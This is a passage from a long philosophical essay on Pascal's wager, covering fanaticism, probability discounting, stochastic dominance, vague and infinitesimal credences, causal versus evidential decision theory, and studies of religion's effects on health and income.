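
Wilkinson thinks Monton's argument fails for moral choices, because so many people make them that some of their unlikely bets will succeed. For choices about one's own life, he finds it reasonable to care how that life will actually go. Pascal's bettor is making a choice about his own life, so Monton's argument is strongest when applied to the wager.

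A rule that ignores every outcome below a certain probability is hard to state, because it depends on what counts as one outcome. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so a rule that counted them separately could ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Under this rule, a person may decline a costly wager if her credence is small enough, but the tie-breaker still favours wagering when it costs her nothing.

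It is also unclear which small chances we should ignore. Hájek and Jackson take an example from Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of people if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems much more sensible than paying the mugger, although both chances are tiny.

Kosonen objects that people who ignore small chances can lose money for nothing. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024, summarised on PhilArchive), she shows that they violate *independence*. Under this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when there is only some fixed chance that you will get to play the one you choose.

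Such a violation can cost money. Suppose Anna ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. She prefers a 1 in 500 chance of $1,000,000, worth $2,000 on average, to a sure $100. She holds a ticket that gives her that 1 in 500 chance, but only if she first wins a draw with a 1 in 4 chance. Her overall chance of the million is 1 in 2,000, which she ignores, so she pays $1 to swap the ticket for one that pays $100 if she wins the draw. If she wins it, the original ticket would give her a 1 in 500 chance of the million, so she pays another $1 to swap back. She ends up where she would have been without swapping, but $1 poorer if she loses the draw and $2 poorer if she wins it.

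Anna could avoid the loss by foreseeing that she would change back. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the problem still undermines ignoring small chances.

None of the solutions is comfortable, and philosophers still disagree about which to accept. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the argument from distant galaxies and a related argument by Wilkinson. Hájek and Jackson report his later verdict that the situation is "unstable", because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable because we cannot satisfy them in full generality. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* takes the other side and describes fanaticism as extremely counterintuitive.

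### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's earlier *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) proposed a decision rule that makes the costly wager optional without ignoring any chance. The rule relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level or better, and for some level it gives a higher chance.

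Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, because both give a 0.5 chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2. It does not weakly dominate the heads ticket, because it pays less if the coin lands heads. Still, it is hard to think of a reason to choose the heads ticket if you care only about the money.

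Nearly everyone accepts that we should reject stochastically dominated options. Tarsney explores the bolder idea that this is the only requirement, so any option that isn't stochastically dominated is permissible. He applies the rule to four wagers.

- In the *costly* wager, declining gives you 10 for certain. Wagering gives you 9 with probability 0.99 and the infinite reward with probability 0.01.
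- In the *costless* wager, declining again gives you 10. Wagering gives you 10 with probability 0.99 and the infinite reward with probability 0.01.
- In the *regular* wager, both options give you either 10 or the infinite reward, but the chance of the reward is 0.01 with one and 0.1 with the other.
- In the *angry god* wager, both options give you 9 with probability 0.9. The first adds a 0.09 chance of −∞ and a 0.01 chance of ∞, and the second has these two chances the other way round.

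To apply the rule, we need the chance of doing at least as well as each possible outcome.

| Wager | Option | At least 9 | At least 10 | Infinite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Decline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Wager | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Costless | Decline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Wager | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Regular | Smaller chance | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| | Larger chance | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Angry god | First | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
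| | Second | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the costly wager, declining gives a higher chance of at least 10, and wagering gives a higher chance of the infinite reward. Neither option dominates, so the dominance rule permits both, whereas expected utility theory requires you to wager. In the costless wager, wagering is as good as declining in the first two columns and better in the last, so both rules require it.

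In the regular wager, as in the choice between wagering outright and leaving it to a coin, the two options have the same expected utility, but the one with the larger chance of the reward stochastically dominates the other. In the angry god wager, each option's expected utility contains ∞ − ∞, so expected utility theory can't rank them. Stochastic dominance favours the second option, which is better in every column of the table.

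Used alone, the rule is so permissive that it allows you to choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney replies that we never face such choices in isolation, because we are always uncertain about everything else that contributes to the final outcome.

### The least a wagerer must pay

He explains the effect of this *background uncertainty* with the story of Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 1 in 10 chance of 1,500. Either choice seems permissible. Now suppose he also has a magic box that will later add or subtract a random number of years, often many thousands. Choosing the 100 years no longer guarantees him anything, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the 100 years, so Methuselah should take it.

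The same effect puts a minimum price on Pascal's wager. Let *B*(*x*) be the chance that everything apart from this choice leaves the wagerer with a total below *x*, and suppose she could have a sure payment *t* instead of a chance *p* of the infinite reward. If she takes the payment, her chance of ending below *x* is *B*(*x* − *t*). If she wagers, she ends below *x* only if she misses the reward and her background total is below *x*, which has a chance of (1 − *p*) × *B*(*x*). Wagering is therefore required if, for every *x*,

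(1 − *p*) × *B*(*x*) < *B*(*x* − *t*)

Tarsney uses a *Laplace distribution*, which peaks in the middle and falls exponentially on both sides, with a scale of 1,000. Half the time, the total is within about 693 of the middle. In the lower half, moving down by *t* multiplies *B* by e^(−*t*/1,000), and the condition is easier to meet in the upper half. So she must wager as long as e^(−*t*/1,000) is more than 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.01, the limit is *t* = −1,000 × ln 0.99, or about 10.05. She must give up a sure 10 for the wager but may refuse to give up 11.

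For small credences the minimum price is roughly *p* × 1,000, so the infinite reward can oblige her to give up only about as much as a finite reward of 1,000 would under the threshold *c*/*G*. If a religious life costs her 50 and her credence is 0.01, the scale of her uncertainty has to be about 5,000 before she is obliged to wager.

The figure of 10 assumes that her background total is independent of her choice and of whether she gets the reward, that the payoffs are additive, and that extreme values of the total are not too unlikely. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve, which falls away faster than an exponential, the minimum price would be zero.

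Tarsney argues for exponential or heavier tails mainly in the case of people who care about the total value in the universe, since nobody knows how large the universe is. He thinks a scale of at least a billion lives is reasonable for them, and at that scale even very small chances oblige them to give up a lot. He thinks a person who cares only about her own welfare plausibly has uncertainty of the right shape too, but its scale must be much smaller. If the scale is 20 happy years, a 1 in 100 chance of heaven obliges her to give up about ten weeks. If Bostrom's Pascal has a scale of 10,000 happy days, he must give up less than a millionth of a second of happiness for the mugger's offer, so he may keep his wallet.

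The proposal has some of the oddity that Beckstead and Thomas find in a limit on utility, because what you must give up depends on how uncertain you are about things your choice can't affect. Tarsney admits that this is surprising and tries to make it seem natural with Methuselah's box. This works fairly well for a single life, where all the years belong to the same person, but it is harder to accept that uncertainty about distant galaxies could oblige someone to go to mass.

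### A credence of zero, or infinitely close to it

Someone whose credence in God is 0 has no expected reward to weigh against the cost. Hájek and Jackson point out that such a person need not be certain that there is no God. The probability that a radium atom will decay at exactly noon is 0, because it could decay at any of uncountably many instants, but it could still decay at noon. So a person might think it possible that God exists and still have a credence of 0 that he does.

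Pascal's dominance argument still gives someone who thinks God possible a reason to wager if wagering costs nothing, but not if it costs anything.

Defenders of regularity, which reserves a credence of 0 for contradictions, would still object, because no number of miracles could ever raise her credence.

An *infinitesimal* credence is above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Pascal seems to have this case in mind when he considers a game with "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you", and says it would still be right to play if the prize were infinite enough. Hájek and Jackson think this is the first reference to infinitesimal probability. Pascal then sets the case aside, because he takes the chances against God to be finite in number.

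Graham Oppy noted that whether an infinitesimal credence defeats the wager depends on how it compares with the reward. Suppose salvation is worth the surreal number ω and a religious life means giving up 50 units of utility.

- With a credence of 1/ω, the chance of salvation is worth 1, and she should decline.
- With a credence of 100/ω, it is worth 100, and she should wager.
- With a credence of 1/ω and a reward of ω², it is worth ω, and no finite cost could outweigh it.

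Sylvia Wenmackers examined the same question and found that the wager succeeds more easily the larger the reward is relative to the credence. She also asked whether people can have infinitesimal credences. Even if they can, it is hard to see how a person could tell whether hers was 1/ω or 100/ω except by asking herself whether she would accept a bet like Pascal's, in which case her credence can't help her decide.

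### A range of credences, or none at all

Most people's credences are not exact. Someone selling a house may think she is at least as likely as not to get the asking price, but be unable to say more. We can represent her credence as a range from 1/2 to 1. Hájek argued in 2000 that a person whose credence that God exists is a range that includes 0 can resist Pascal's argument.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, sets out the argument before attacking it. Suppose a person's credence in God is vague over the range from 0 to 0.01, and that if God does not exist, a believer's life is worth 50 and an unbeliever's 100. At a credence of 0, believing has an expected value of 50 and not believing 100. At every other credence in the range, the expected value of believing is infinite. Not believing is therefore better at 0 and believing is better at 0.01, so on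 this argument rationality does not require her to believe.

Duncan's first objection is that a probability range including 0 is dogmatic, because no evidence can raise its lower end. He is not a believer, but he says that a booming voice and the parting of a sea before many witnesses would change his mind. If a person's range is 0–0.01, even evidence a million times more likely if God exists than if he doesn't would only stretch it to 0–0.9999. She would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists.

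This seems a strong objection to a range that reaches exactly 0. Hájek and Jackson add that Susanna Rinard also appeals to regularity to reject such a range if God's existence is contingent. They suggest that the lower end could be infinitesimal instead, but then the outcome depends again on how small the infinitesimal is.

His second objection is that she can still choose sensibly between options whose expected utilities are ranges. Imagine a free choice between two lottery tickets. One pays $3,000 with a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between $0 and $2,000. The other pays $5,997 with a chance between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between $1,999 and $5,997. The ranges overlap by a dollar, so a rule that Hájek suggested for comparing whole ranges does not rank the tickets, but surely anyone should take the second one.

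Duncan tries three rules that do give verdicts. One takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected utilities in each range, and another minimises your maximum possible regret. Both favour belief because its range includes ∞. But they let the infinite reward outweigh everything else, just as expected utility theory does, so they won't persuade anyone who distrusts tiny chances of vast rewards.

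The third rule, *maximin*, compares only the worst expected utilities. If God would not make unbelievers worse off than they would be without him, this rule favours unbelief, 100 to 50. Suppose instead that he punishes unbelievers, so that an unbeliever's outcome if God exists is −49,900. If *x* is the top of her range, the worst expected utility of unbelief is 100 − 50,000*x*. This is below 50 when *x* is more than 1 in 1,000, and maximin then favours belief. That threshold is the loss from a mistaken faith (50) divided by the loss from the punishment (50,000), so it works like *c*/*G*, but applies to the top of the range instead of a single credence.

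Finally, a person might assign no probability to God's existence, not even a vague one. The *apophatic* tradition, which holds that God is beyond all human description, may support this position.

Hájek and Jackson conclude that the expected utility argument can't begin if a person assigns no probability to God's existence, because a missing probability multiplied by ∞ has no value. Such a person can still use the dominance argument, but only if they would lose nothing by believing.

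## When belief is free and every possibility is counted

A person who would lose nothing by believing can have a reason to believe without an infinite reward or an exact credence in God, but only if her decision table meets six conditions.

1. The list of options leaves none out.
2. The list of states leaves none out.
3. She can come to believe if she chooses to.
4. Believing costs her nothing.
5. Her choice doesn't affect which state holds.
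6. No state treats a believer worse than an unbeliever.

At least one state must also reward belief. Suppose she has a credence of 0.02 in a god who gives a reward of 1,000 only to believers. In every other state, believers and unbelievers get the same result, *x*, which may vary from state to state.

| | A god rewards belief (0.02) | Belief makes no difference (0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | 1,000 | *x* |
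| Don't believe | 0 | *x* |

Believing weakly dominates not believing, because it is better in the left-hand column and just as good in the other. Its expected utility is higher by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so expected utility theory requires her to believe, as it would at any credence above zero.

Someone who thinks reason demands only a good enough result might still be content with *x*. Hájek and Jackson answer that a finite result is nowhere near good enough when an infinite one is available, but this reply doesn't work for a reward of 1,000. Someone could also resist if Rescher's forgiving God is possible and the reward is infinite, because belief and unbelief then have the same expected utility, although belief still weakly dominates.

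### Dropping the conditions one at a time

The next table keeps the credence at 0.02 and the reward at 1,000 but drops one condition in each row. The third column gives the value of believing minus the value of not believing.

| Condition dropped | Example | Advantage of believing | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 | Nothing |
| All options listed | The god rewards honest seekers too | 20 over denial, 0 over seeking | Belief is no longer the only best option |
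| All states listed | Unlisted states have a total credence of 0.03 | Between −10 and 50 | The sum has no definite sign |
| Belief obtainable | A free attempt works 4 times in 10 | 8 | She can only choose to try |
| No cost | Belief costs 25 | −5 | Dominance fails, and here expected utility does too |
| Choice doesn't affect states | Belief shortens lives | −10 | Dominance gives the wrong answer |
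| No penalty for belief | A hostile god has a credence of 0.01 | 10 | Dominance fails, but expected utility still favours belief |

Leaving out a state is a bigger problem than leaving out an option, because nobody has said what happens in that state. The range from −10 to 50 assumes that the missing states cannot help or harm a believer by more than 1,000, so they add or subtract at most 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. Adding a column headed "anything else" would complete the list, but she would still have to say how believers and unbelievers fare in it.

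Dropping the assumption that the wagerer can believe at will weakens the argument least. A free attempt to believe that might succeed is still at least as good as no attempt in every state, so trying weakly dominates not trying. The two options tie only if she has no chance of success.

### When the choice changes the odds

Belief can be free in every state and still be a bad bet. Suppose a woman is considering joining a sect that forbids blood transfusions. A long life is worth 150 to her and a short one 50, and membership adds an expected 20 to either from the chance of heaven. But joining lowers her chance of a long life from 0.9 to 0.6, so her expected value is 130 if she joins and 140 if she doesn't.

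| | Long life | Short life | Chance of a long life | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | 170 | 70 | 0.6 | 130 |
| Don't believe | 150 | 50 | 0.9 | 140 |

Believing is better by 20 in both columns of the table, yet she does better not to believe, because believing raises the odds of the worse column.

*Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter by Michael Titelbaum, illustrates the mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. He has forgotten that studying affects whether he passes. Titelbaum assigns utilities of 18 to passing after studying, 20 to passing without studying, −5 to failing after studying and −3 to failing without studying. If studying raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected utility is 15.7 for studying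 and 3.9 for not studying.

L. J. Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms, avoided the problem by requiring states that are independent of the agent's acts. Richard Jeffrey worried that people might not always be able to find such states. He replaced the credence in each state with the credence in that state *given the act*, which gives the figures of 130 and 140. The sect's effect on her health can also be counted in the cost of belief. She loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 in expectation, more than the 20 she gains.

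Jeffrey's formula has its own problem, which matters if God has already chosen whom to save. Titelbaum imagines a drinker deciding whether to order a third appletini. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one and more likely to become smokers, though the drink doesn't cause the smoking. If the link is strong enough, the drinker should refuse under Jeffrey's formula, because ordering would be evidence that he will become a smoker. Brian Skyrms called this kind of abstinence "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms." In response to such cases, philosophers developed *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act causes.

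Suppose someone believes that God chose the elect long ago and that wagering is a sign of having been chosen. She thinks her chance of being among the elect is 0.02 if she wagers and 0.01 if she doesn't. Salvation is worth 1,000, and wagering lowers her utility by 5. By Jeffrey's formula, wagering is worth 20 − 5 = 15 and not wagering is worth 10, so she should wager. By causal decision theory she should not, because wagering can't change God's choice and leaves her 5 worse off. If belief is free, wagering is worth 10 more than not wagering by Jeffrey's formula, but the two are equally good by causal decision theory. A strict Jansenist who accepts causal decision theory therefore has no reason to wager, even when belief is free.

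### How much likelier must the rewarding god be?

Most people can't rule out a hostile god, and few think belief is entirely free. So let *r* be a person's credence in a state that rewards belief with a gain of *G*, let *s* be her credence in a state that punishes belief with a loss of *G*, and let *c* be the cost of belief. Her choice doesn't affect which state is actual.

| | Belief rewarded (*r*) | Belief punished (*s*) | Belief makes no difference (1 − *r* − *s*) |
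|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | *G* − *c* | −*G* − *c* | −*c* |
| Don't believe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of believing is

*r*(*G* − *c*) + *s*(−*G* − *c*) + (1 − *r* − *s*)(−*c*)

The three terms in *c* add up to −*c*, because the credences add up to 1. What remains is (*r* − *s*)*G* − *c*, which gives the same condition as for Mougin and Sober's finite wagers. Believing pays when

*r* − *s* > *c* / *G*

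With *r* at 0.02, *s* at 0.01 and *G* at 1,000, the left-hand side is 0.01 and believing is worth 10 − *c*, so the wager holds for any cost below 10. Only the gap between the credences matters, so the same limit applies to someone who gives the rewarding god 0.31 and the hostile god 0.30, although she is far more open to religion.

Duncan derives a condition of the same form for his table, in which each possible god saves only Christians, only Muslims or only sceptics. He allows the worldly results of belief to differ from state to state, and replaces *c* with an average of the losses, weighted by credence. He also allows the cost of faith to be zero for a believer who reaches heaven, which raises the highest acceptable cost in the example from 10 to about 10.2.

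If belief is free, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes *r* > *s*. The size of the reward no longer matters, but she still has to judge which god is likelier. She has to do that from the evidence, since the payoffs have no bearing on it.

Some of the evidence is moral. Duncan objects to gods who save people selectively, so he puts the credence in any such god at a small fraction of 1% at most. He doesn't put it at zero because he can't be certain that his moral argument is right. If *r* is at most 0.001, the reward must be more than 1,000 times the cost before belief is worthwhile, even if there is no chance of a hostile god.

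A defender could try to raise *r* by saying that God saves people who ask for forgiveness, and that belief is needed only because nobody asks forgiveness of a being they think does not exist. Forgiveness changes a person's moral standing, so it would not be arbitrary to favour the forgiven. Duncan replies that remorse is what matters, and that a wrongdoer should seek forgiveness from the people she has wronged. A god who ignored her remorse until she expressed it to him would be legalistic or narcissistic. A reader who finds this too harsh on the Christian view will have a higher *r* than Duncan, and may have good reason to believe.

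A larger reward can't make belief clearly the better bet for someone who can't say which of the two gods is more likely. Suppose belief costs 10, and the most she can say is that *r* − *s* lies between −0.001 and 0.001. With a reward of 1,000, the gap must exceed 0.01, which is outside her range, so she should decline. With a reward of a million, it must exceed only 0.00001, which is inside her range, so the condition doesn't settle the choice. The same is true of any larger reward, because her range includes gaps below zero.

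### Several beliefs, only one of which she can hold

With several religions to choose from, each belief has its own *r*, *s* and *c*. The value of holding belief number *i* is

(*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*)*G* − *cᵢ*

She should hold the belief with the highest value, or none if every value is negative. The credence *rᵢ* covers every state that rewards the belief, not only the state in which the belief is true. Duncan points out that a Christian who believes in a god who saves all virtuous people can still receive the reward if the god who exists saves only Christians.

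Here are three beliefs, with a reward of 1,000.

| Belief | *r* | *s* | Cost | Value if free | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.002 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Belief C is the most likely to earn the reward, B is the best bet if all three are free, and A is the best once costs are counted. So even a belief that costs nothing in itself can be a mistake, because holding it means giving up a better one.

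The punishments may also come from rival gods. Suppose again that each god rewards his own followers by *G*, punishes the followers of other gods by *G* and leaves unbelievers alone. Let *p* be her credence in one of these gods and *P* her total credence in all of them. Following him is worth *pG* − (*P* − *p*)*G* = (2*p* − *P*)*G*. Even if belief is free, this is positive only when *p* is more than half of *P*, so she must think him more likely than all his rivals put together.

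Take three gods with credences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and a reward of 1,000.

| | Gods ignore everyone but their followers | Gods punish only rivals' followers | Gods punish rivals' followers and unbelievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one of the likeliest gods | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Follow none | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The agent's credences and the reward are the same in every column, so whether she should take up a free belief depends on whether the gods dislike heresy more than unbelief.

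### Rewards and punishments of different sizes

If the hostile god's punishment is a loss of *L* instead of *G*, believing pays when

*rG* − *sL* > *c*

With *r* at 0.02, *s* at 0.01 and *G* at 1,000, a free belief is worth holding only if *L* is below 2,000. If it costs 5, *L* must be below 1,500. Even when belief is free, a god half as likely as his rival cancels the rival's advantage if *L* is twice *G*, so checking whether *r* is greater than *s* is no longer enough.

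Duncan's version has a gap because its table gives salvation the same finite value for every god, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption. He says the number stands for a good beyond comparison and doesn't measure it, which he hopes will prevent a bidding war between sects. But if the sceptics' heaven were three times as good as the Christians', a Christian god twice as likely as the sceptics' god would be the worse bet, however good both heavens were.

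### Which kinds of dominance make belief a requirement?

Weak dominance is one of several kinds of dominance, which differ in how well they hold up when the credence in the rewarding state is zero or when the choice affects the states.

| Kind | What it requires | If the rewarding state has credence 0 | If the choice affects the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance | At least as good in every state, better in one | Expected utilities may tie | Can mislead |
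| Strict dominance | Better in every state | Still better | Can mislead |
| Superdominance | Worst result at least as good as the other option's best, and better in one state | Expected utilities may tie | Never worse, but may tie |
| Superduperdominance | Worst result better than the other option's best | Still better | Still better |

Pascal's opening argument relies on superdominance. Hájek (2012), in *Blaise and Bayes*, strengthens the argument in two ways that fit Pascal's text and concludes that it is still invalid. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he considers a series of increasingly strong kinds of superdominance and finds that none makes wagering a requirement. The basic problem is that wagering for and against God tie for a strict atheist, and a larger prize doesn't break the tie.

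Pascal could reply that reason can decide nothing, so his reader has no credence in God, not even 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as apparently valid in that case, but notes that Pascal later assumes a positive credence. Anyone who accepts both arguments would have to have a credence and also lack one.

Someone can also think that God might exist and still have a credence of 0 in God's existence. If belief is free, dominance gives her a reason to believe, since she might win and can't lose. But Pascal needs it to be irrational for her to refuse, and that is much less clear.

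Superduperdominance, Hájek's name for the form of Pascal's fourth argument, avoids these difficulties. In that argument, Pascal promises that the wagerer will "gain in this life". The Stanford Encyclopedia ranks the four results, and the table numbers them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1: salvation | 2: a better life on earth |
| Wager against God | 4: misery | 3: an ordinary life on earth |

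The worst outcome for the wagerer is better than the best outcome for anyone else. She therefore does not need to assign probabilities, and the argument is valid even if God's existence is impossible. It is hardly a wager, since she gains whatever happens. The argument succeeds only if the table is accurate, and in particular only if religious people are better off in this life.

The table also has to be complete. If we add a column for a god who damns wagerers, the worst result of wagering becomes damnation. Superduperdominance then fails however improbable that god is, because the argument uses no credences and so can't give an unlikely god less weight. A person who would have to try to believe might also fail, and then she may miss the earthly gains as well as the heavenly ones.

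Stochastic dominance, the basis of Tarsney's decision rule, does use credences, and it handles hostile gods better. Suppose belief is free and the hostile god saves unbelievers rather than damning believers. With *r* at 0.02 and *s* at 0.01, believing gives a 0.02 chance of salvation and not believing gives 0.01, with no other differences. Believing stochastically dominates, so nearly every decision theory requires it. This holds however good salvation is, even if its value is infinite.

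If the hostile god damns believers instead, believing gives a 0.02 chance of salvation and a 0.01 chance of damnation, and not believing gives neither. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, and a person with a horror of damnation could refuse to believe even when belief is free. Under expected utility theory, the two hostile gods count the same, because each leaves the unbeliever better off than the believer by *G*.

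### Changing the table or changing the rule

When belief has a cost, dominance fails, and a defender who wants to keep Pascal's infinite reward has to repair the argument another way. In *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2018) concludes that all three of Pascal's arguments, as Hacking reconstructed them, are invalid. He then reviews twelve valid reformulations, each of which changes either the decision table or the decision rule, and notes where they depart from what Pascal wrote.

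Several versions of the wager change the table by replacing ∞ with a surreal number, a very large finite number, a pair of earthly and heavenly scores, or a long-run average, and then apply the usual rule of maximising expected utility. Superduperdominance also depends on changing the table, because it puts an earthly gain where the first argument had "nothing changes".

Other versions change the rule. Schlesinger's tie-breaking principle leaves ∞ in the table. Bartha's relative utilities are usually counted here too, though they also rewrite the entries. His basic quantity compares outcomes A and B from a baseline Z:

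(*U*(A) − *U*(Z)) / (*U*(B) − *U*(Z))

With staying at home worth 0, the weekend away 50 and the week away 100, this gives the earlier figure of ½.

Philosophers have proposed another rule for infinite cases, not only for the wager, which compares options by their expected *difference*. Suppose two St Petersburg games use the same coin tosses, but one always pays a dollar more. Both have infinite expected value, so the usual rule can't rank them. The expected difference is a dollar, however, so the new rule ranks the game that pays more higher.

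Making damnation infinitely bad requires both kinds of change. The coin toss then has an undefined expected utility, so it no longer ties with wagering outright. But wagering outright still doesn't have the highest expected utility because, as Hájek and Jackson say of a similar case, an infinite value doesn't exceed an undefined one.

Hájek's 2012 essay therefore defends new rules for comparing infinite values with indeterminate ones. The index of Bartha and Pasternack's 2018 volume, which contains his survey, lists one called "weak precisificational dominance". Presumably, this rule compares the options under every way of making an undefined sum precise. None of these gives the coin toss more than ∞, and some give it less, so wagering is at least as good under all of them and better under some. This is weak dominance applied to ways of making a number precise instead of to states of the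 world.

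## Three wagers that come close to costing nothing

Few real decisions meet all six conditions for a free wager, but people have claimed that there is nothing to lose by being religious, acting as if morality were real, or taking antibiotics before dental work.

### Belief that pays in this life

Pascal ends the wager by asking what harm could come to someone who takes his advice. He answers that she will be "faithful, humble, grateful, generous, a sincere friend, truthful", and will finally see that she has bet on something certain, for which she has "given nothing." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes "certain" to describe her gain, not God's existence.

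This is the argument that relies on superduperdominance, so it fails if even one kind of wagerer is worse off in this life than she would have been as an unbeliever. A convert whose family disowns her may well be worse off. Unbelievers can also have the virtues Pascal lists, and much of the benefit of those virtues goes to other people.

Jeff Jordan's version needs less. In *Theistic Belief and Religious Uncertainty* (2008), he calls it the "Jamesian wager", after William James, who thought religion gives people zest and peace of mind. Jordan's table includes a "deviant" god who rewards both his own followers and people with no religion.

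| | God exists | No god exists | A deviant god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | A better life | Finite |
| Believe in neither | Finite | An ordinary life | ∞ |
| Believe in the deviant god | Finite | An ordinary life or worse | ∞ |

Jordan assumes that the finite results in the outer columns are all equally bad. Every option then has the same best result and the same worst result, and the options differ only in the middle column.

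1. In a forced decision without known probabilities, if one option's best and worst results match those of its rivals and its other results are better, you should choose it. Jordan calls this the Next Best Thing Principle.
2. If there is no god, believing in God has a better outcome than the alternatives.
3. The best outcome of believing in God is as good as the alternatives' best, and its worst is no worse than theirs.

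Therefore you should believe in God.

The Next Best Thing Principle takes no account of how likely each god is. Suppose the reward is 1,000 instead of ∞, someone gives God a credence of 0.01 and the deviant god 0.02, and belief improves her earthly life by 5. Believing in God is then worth about 5 less than believing in neither, because she gains 10 from the chance that God exists and about 5 from the chance that neither does, but loses 20 from the chance that the deviant god exists. Under the principle, she should still believe.

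Jordan could reply that his principle applies only to people with no such credences. In *Religion and Secular Utility*, Duncan explains that the wager applies only when the arguments for and against God are about equally strong. This restriction lets Jordan accept moderate evidentialism, the view that we should follow the evidence where it settles a question, unless we have a good reason not to.

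To show that there can be such reasons, Jordan imagines extraterrestrials who will destroy the Earth unless you take a pill that makes you disbelieve something you have good evidence for. Jordan argues that taking the pill is your duty, and that doing your duty is never irrational. But a somewhat happier life is a much weaker reason than saving humanity, so Jordan needs the evidence to be balanced. Duncan grants this for the sake of argument but doubts that most philosophers would agree.

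A tie between God and no god also doesn't settle how likely the deviant god is. If she gives God a credence near one half and the deviant god almost none, any large finite reward already favours belief, and the earthly benefit hardly matters. The earthly benefit decides the question only if she thinks the two gods are equally likely or can't compare them. In that case Jordan's tie-breaker is sensible, provided premise 2 is true.

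### Is it belief that helps?

Jordan counts belief as better if believers do better on average in either happiness or length of life and no worse in the other. On happiness, he cites a review of 100 studies, 80% of which reported at least one significant positive correlation between religious belief and life satisfaction. That count doesn't measure the size of the effect. He also cites a University of Minnesota study of 3,300 parents of twins, in which the correlation between religious commitment and happiness was 0.07. Religious commitment therefore accounted for about half of one percent (0.07 squared) of the variation in happiness.

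The evidence on length of life is stronger. Jordan cites an analysis from 2000 that combined 29 studies covering about 125,000 people. People who went to religious services at least weekly had a death rate 25–33% lower than others over follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years. Duncan warns that a book by Richard Sloan accuses researchers in this field of overlooking other differences between religious and non-religious people, and of changing their hypotheses to fit their data.

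Shanshan Li, Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in *Association of Religious Service Attendance With Mortality Among Women* (2016). They followed 74,534 American nurses who had no heart disease or cancer at the start, 13,537 of whom died between 1996 and 2012. Women who attended services more than once a week had a death rate about a third lower than women who never attended, after adjustment for lifestyle, health risks and earlier attendance. The researchers estimated that social support and less smoking each explained a little under a quarter of the difference.

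Nobody assigned these women to go to church, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. Even if churchgoing did lengthen their lives, the study compares women by attendance, not belief. It counts an unbeliever who sings in the choir every week as a regular attender, but not a devout woman who prays at home.

Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan came closer to testing religious teaching itself in *Randomizing Religion* (2021). They worked with an evangelical charity in the Philippines that ran weekly sessions for very poor families over about four months. The study randomized which of more than 6,000 households were invited to classes in Christian values and theology. Some households in both groups received training in health and earning a living.

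Six months after the programme ended, the households invited to the religious classes were more religious and had incomes about 9% higher. They were no more satisfied with their lives and rated their economic position lower compared with other people's. Two years later, the difference in how religious they were had disappeared.

Because the selection was random, the invitation probably caused the rise in income. Some of the comparison households also met weekly for the other training, so social contact alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But most of these families were already Christian, and the classes taught values such as perseverance along with doctrine. The trial therefore can't show what an unbeliever would gain from coming to believe in God, and its result on life satisfaction doesn't support premise 2.

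Duncan points out that if the health benefits come from healthy habits and supportive friends, unbelievers can have them too. To defend Jordan's argument, one must show that religious groups provide something secular ones can't. Duncan finds some evidence for this in Richard Sosis's study of two hundred communes founded in nineteenth-century America. After twenty years, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. The religious communes that demanded the greatest sacrifices, such as fasting or giving up alcohol, tended to last longest. Shared belief may hold a group together, but a long-lived commune is not necessarily a happy one, and a member with private doubts could still enjoy its company.

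Schellenberg adds that the benefits don't seem specific to theism. The handbook that Jordan relies on includes only a few studies of non-Western religions, but their results are similar. Buddhist meditation groups also offer community and an optimistic view of the world. According to the Internet Infidels author page *Jeffrey Jordan*, Jordan answers that it would be irresponsible to give up theism's established benefits for a religion with little evidence of comparable ones. That is a fair reply to someone choosing a religion on health grounds alone, but by the same reasoning, better data could change the choice.

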